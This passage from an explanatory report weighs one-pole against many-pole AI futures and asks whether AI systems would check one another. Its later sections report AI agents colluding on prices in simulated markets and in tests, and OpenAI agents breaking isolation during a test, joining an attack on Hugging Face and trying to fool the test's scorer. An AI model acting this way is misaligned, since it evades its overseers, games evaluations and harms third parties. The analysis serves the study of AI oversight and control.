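The model assumes that an attack either succeeds or fails completely, that one successful defence works against all later attacks, and that the rivals clash only once. These assumptions come from cybersecurity and fit conventional war poorly. The model also assumes that the leader's superior capability does not affect whether its attack succeeds. This matters because Bostrom had argued that a lead can widen during development. Suppose an AI system takes nine months to start improving itself rapidly and three more to become superintelligent.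 A project with a six-month lead then finishes three months before its rival reaches the rapid phase. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that a widening lead could matter if an attack's success depended on relative capability.

One commenter on *The polarity problem* expected more realistic models to favour the leader, which could use its information and resources in many ways short of a single attack. The commenter also suggested that AI systems might make agreements they could not break, in which case several poles would behave like one. Such agreements would solve the problem of enforcing treaties, but they would make collusion just as enforceable.

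### The dispute over one pole or many

Some people think multipolarity, which this report has so far treated as worth preserving, is itself the danger. In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch described a catastrophe that happens without a tyrant or a rebellious machine. In his story, companies automate their management because automated firms make deals faster than others. These firms trade more and more with one another, and their managers and regulators gradually lose track of what they produce. Any firm that slows down loses business to the rest. Eventually the network uses up things that people need and machines do not, such as arable land, drinking water and oxygen.

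Critch called this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that continues even if someone replaces or reforms particular participants. He concluded that making each AI system obey its owner would not be enough, and that people also had to work on how the systems interact.

Owners with obedient and very capable AI advisers could all see the disaster coming and still be unable to stop safely alone. Critch's argument is therefore strongest where an agreement to stop would be hardest to enforce. Cheap defence, equal compute and mutual knowledge protect poles from one another, but would do little about harm that all of them cause together.

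Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the US government would have to lead the development of superintelligence through a single national project. He thought a private company could not protect its models from foreign spies, and that superintelligence was too powerful to leave to a chief executive outside the military chain of command. He also argued that a secure project with a clear lead over China could slow down when safety required it. Other supporters of a national project add that America's lead is a temporary chance to secure liberal values worldwide.

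A single American project would leave the US government with no domestic rival to check it and Americans with no second supplier. It would not necessarily produce a single world power, since China would still have its own project.

Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds decentralised technology, makes the case against concentration in *Multipolar AI is Underrated* (2025). She accepts that a multipolar world risks takeovers, widespread access to dangerous weapons, and traps in which each actor's self-interest makes everyone worse off. But she thinks people have examined the dangers of a single pole much less carefully:

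- It could make one set of values permanent, and large institutions tend to stagnate.
- Ultimate power would attract the most ruthless people to the competition for the top job.
- One accident or successful attack could ruin everything.
- A single organisation would test its AI less thoroughly than many outsiders would, so a deceptive system would be more likely to fool it.
- Rivals that expected someone to take over the world might start a war to prevent it.

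Duettmann also points to history, associating unipolar government with totalitarianism and genocide. That argument is weaker than the others, because the totalitarian states of the twentieth century concentrated power at home but all had powerful rivals abroad, and this international balance of power did not save their victims. Her point about ruthless competition is stronger because it applies to any project with no equal, including one with good intentions.

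Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein favour many poles for a statistical reason. Suppose each powerful AI system has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. A world with one system has a 10% chance of a good outcome, while in a world with very many, about a tenth would share those values and be humanity's allies. With ten systems, the chance of at least one ally is 65%. This argument relies heavily on each system's chance being independent of the others'. If developers all used similar methods, the systems might nearly all fail together, and the chance of having an ally would stay close to 10%. Even with allies, people could die in the crossfire of a long conflict between machines, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein admit that this might make a world with one system safer.

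Neither side has good estimates of how likely the disasters are. Duettmann finds the risks hard to compare and claims only that the multipolar option deserves more attention. Which option people should prefer also depends on which failure they expect to recover from. A world with several poles can still become unipolar later, but a pole that has eliminated its rivals may never allow new ones.

### Whether AI systems would check one another

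Several people hope that AI systems will themselves provide some of the restraint. The engineer Eric Drexler argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that AI systems find it harder to collude as their knowledge, abilities and roles become more varied and adversarial. An auditor or competitor, for example, has little reason to cover up for the system it is checking. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* reports a similar proposal for a diverse population of AI systems that balance and correct one another.

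*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes building this into government by treating some AI systems as a fourth power in society, alongside the people, the state and companies. Its checks and balances assume a state that can divide power, and the paper leaves authoritarian countries to a separate inquiry. A ruler who already controls the courts could also control the AI meant to check him.

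Experiments with simulated markets suggest that variety helps less than one might expect from Drexler's argument. In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), AI models from four developers set prices for four competing firms. The models could not communicate, and their instructions did not mention coordination. When all four firms used Claude, they captured 79% of the extra profit a monopoly would earn over competitive firms. Four firms using Gemini captured 72%, and four using DeepSeek captured 24%. Firms using GPT captured none, but only because their prices drifted above the monopoly level.

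Mixing developers did not reliably reduce collusion. Only the market with one model from each developer was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Mixed markets that included Gemini were more collusive than the single-model markets of their members, because Gemini set high prices that the others roughly followed. Lee used each developer's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible, so more capable models might behave differently.

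Whether AI agents collude seems to depend more on how they differ than on who developed them. When Keppo and colleagues paired a patient agent with a short-sighted one, prices fell from 22% to about 10% above the competitive level. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one hardly changed prices, because the larger led and the smaller followed. Prices were 36% above the competitive level with three patient agents, 11% with four and 3% with five. If AI powers behaved similarly, three would be much more prone to collusion than five, and differences in size would not prevent it.

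Greater capability alone does not solve this either. *PROVE* (2026) reports that ten released models colluded in between 14% and 85% of test episodes, and that the model most successful at its tasks, Claude Opus 4.6, colluded in 82%. Training reduced another model's rate to 1%. Governments have a strong reason to train their AI systems not to collude with a rival's systems without their knowledge, but no such reason to train them to refuse a collusive deal that the governments themselves have made.

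Agents have also cooperated outside simulated markets. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to communicate during a cybersecurity test, although the company had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They seem to have joined mainly to learn how to fool the test's automatic scorer. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the agents did not free-ride and often helped their peers when this did not benefit their own tasks.

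The episode is good evidence that running many separate copies of an AI system does not make them check one another. If a government used a thousand agents to guard against misconduct by any one of them, the agents could join forces instead. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* quotes a passage recording that at least one agent refused to take part, but this did not stop the others.

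It is much weaker evidence about systems from rival developers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) identifies the main model as an internal OpenAI system and attributes about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI. The agents were taking the same test and had much the same goal, whereas American and Chinese military systems would have opposing orders. METR's investigation also did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. A better test would give agents from rival developers conflicting goals and a way to communicate, then check whether they reported one another or made a deal against their owners' interests.
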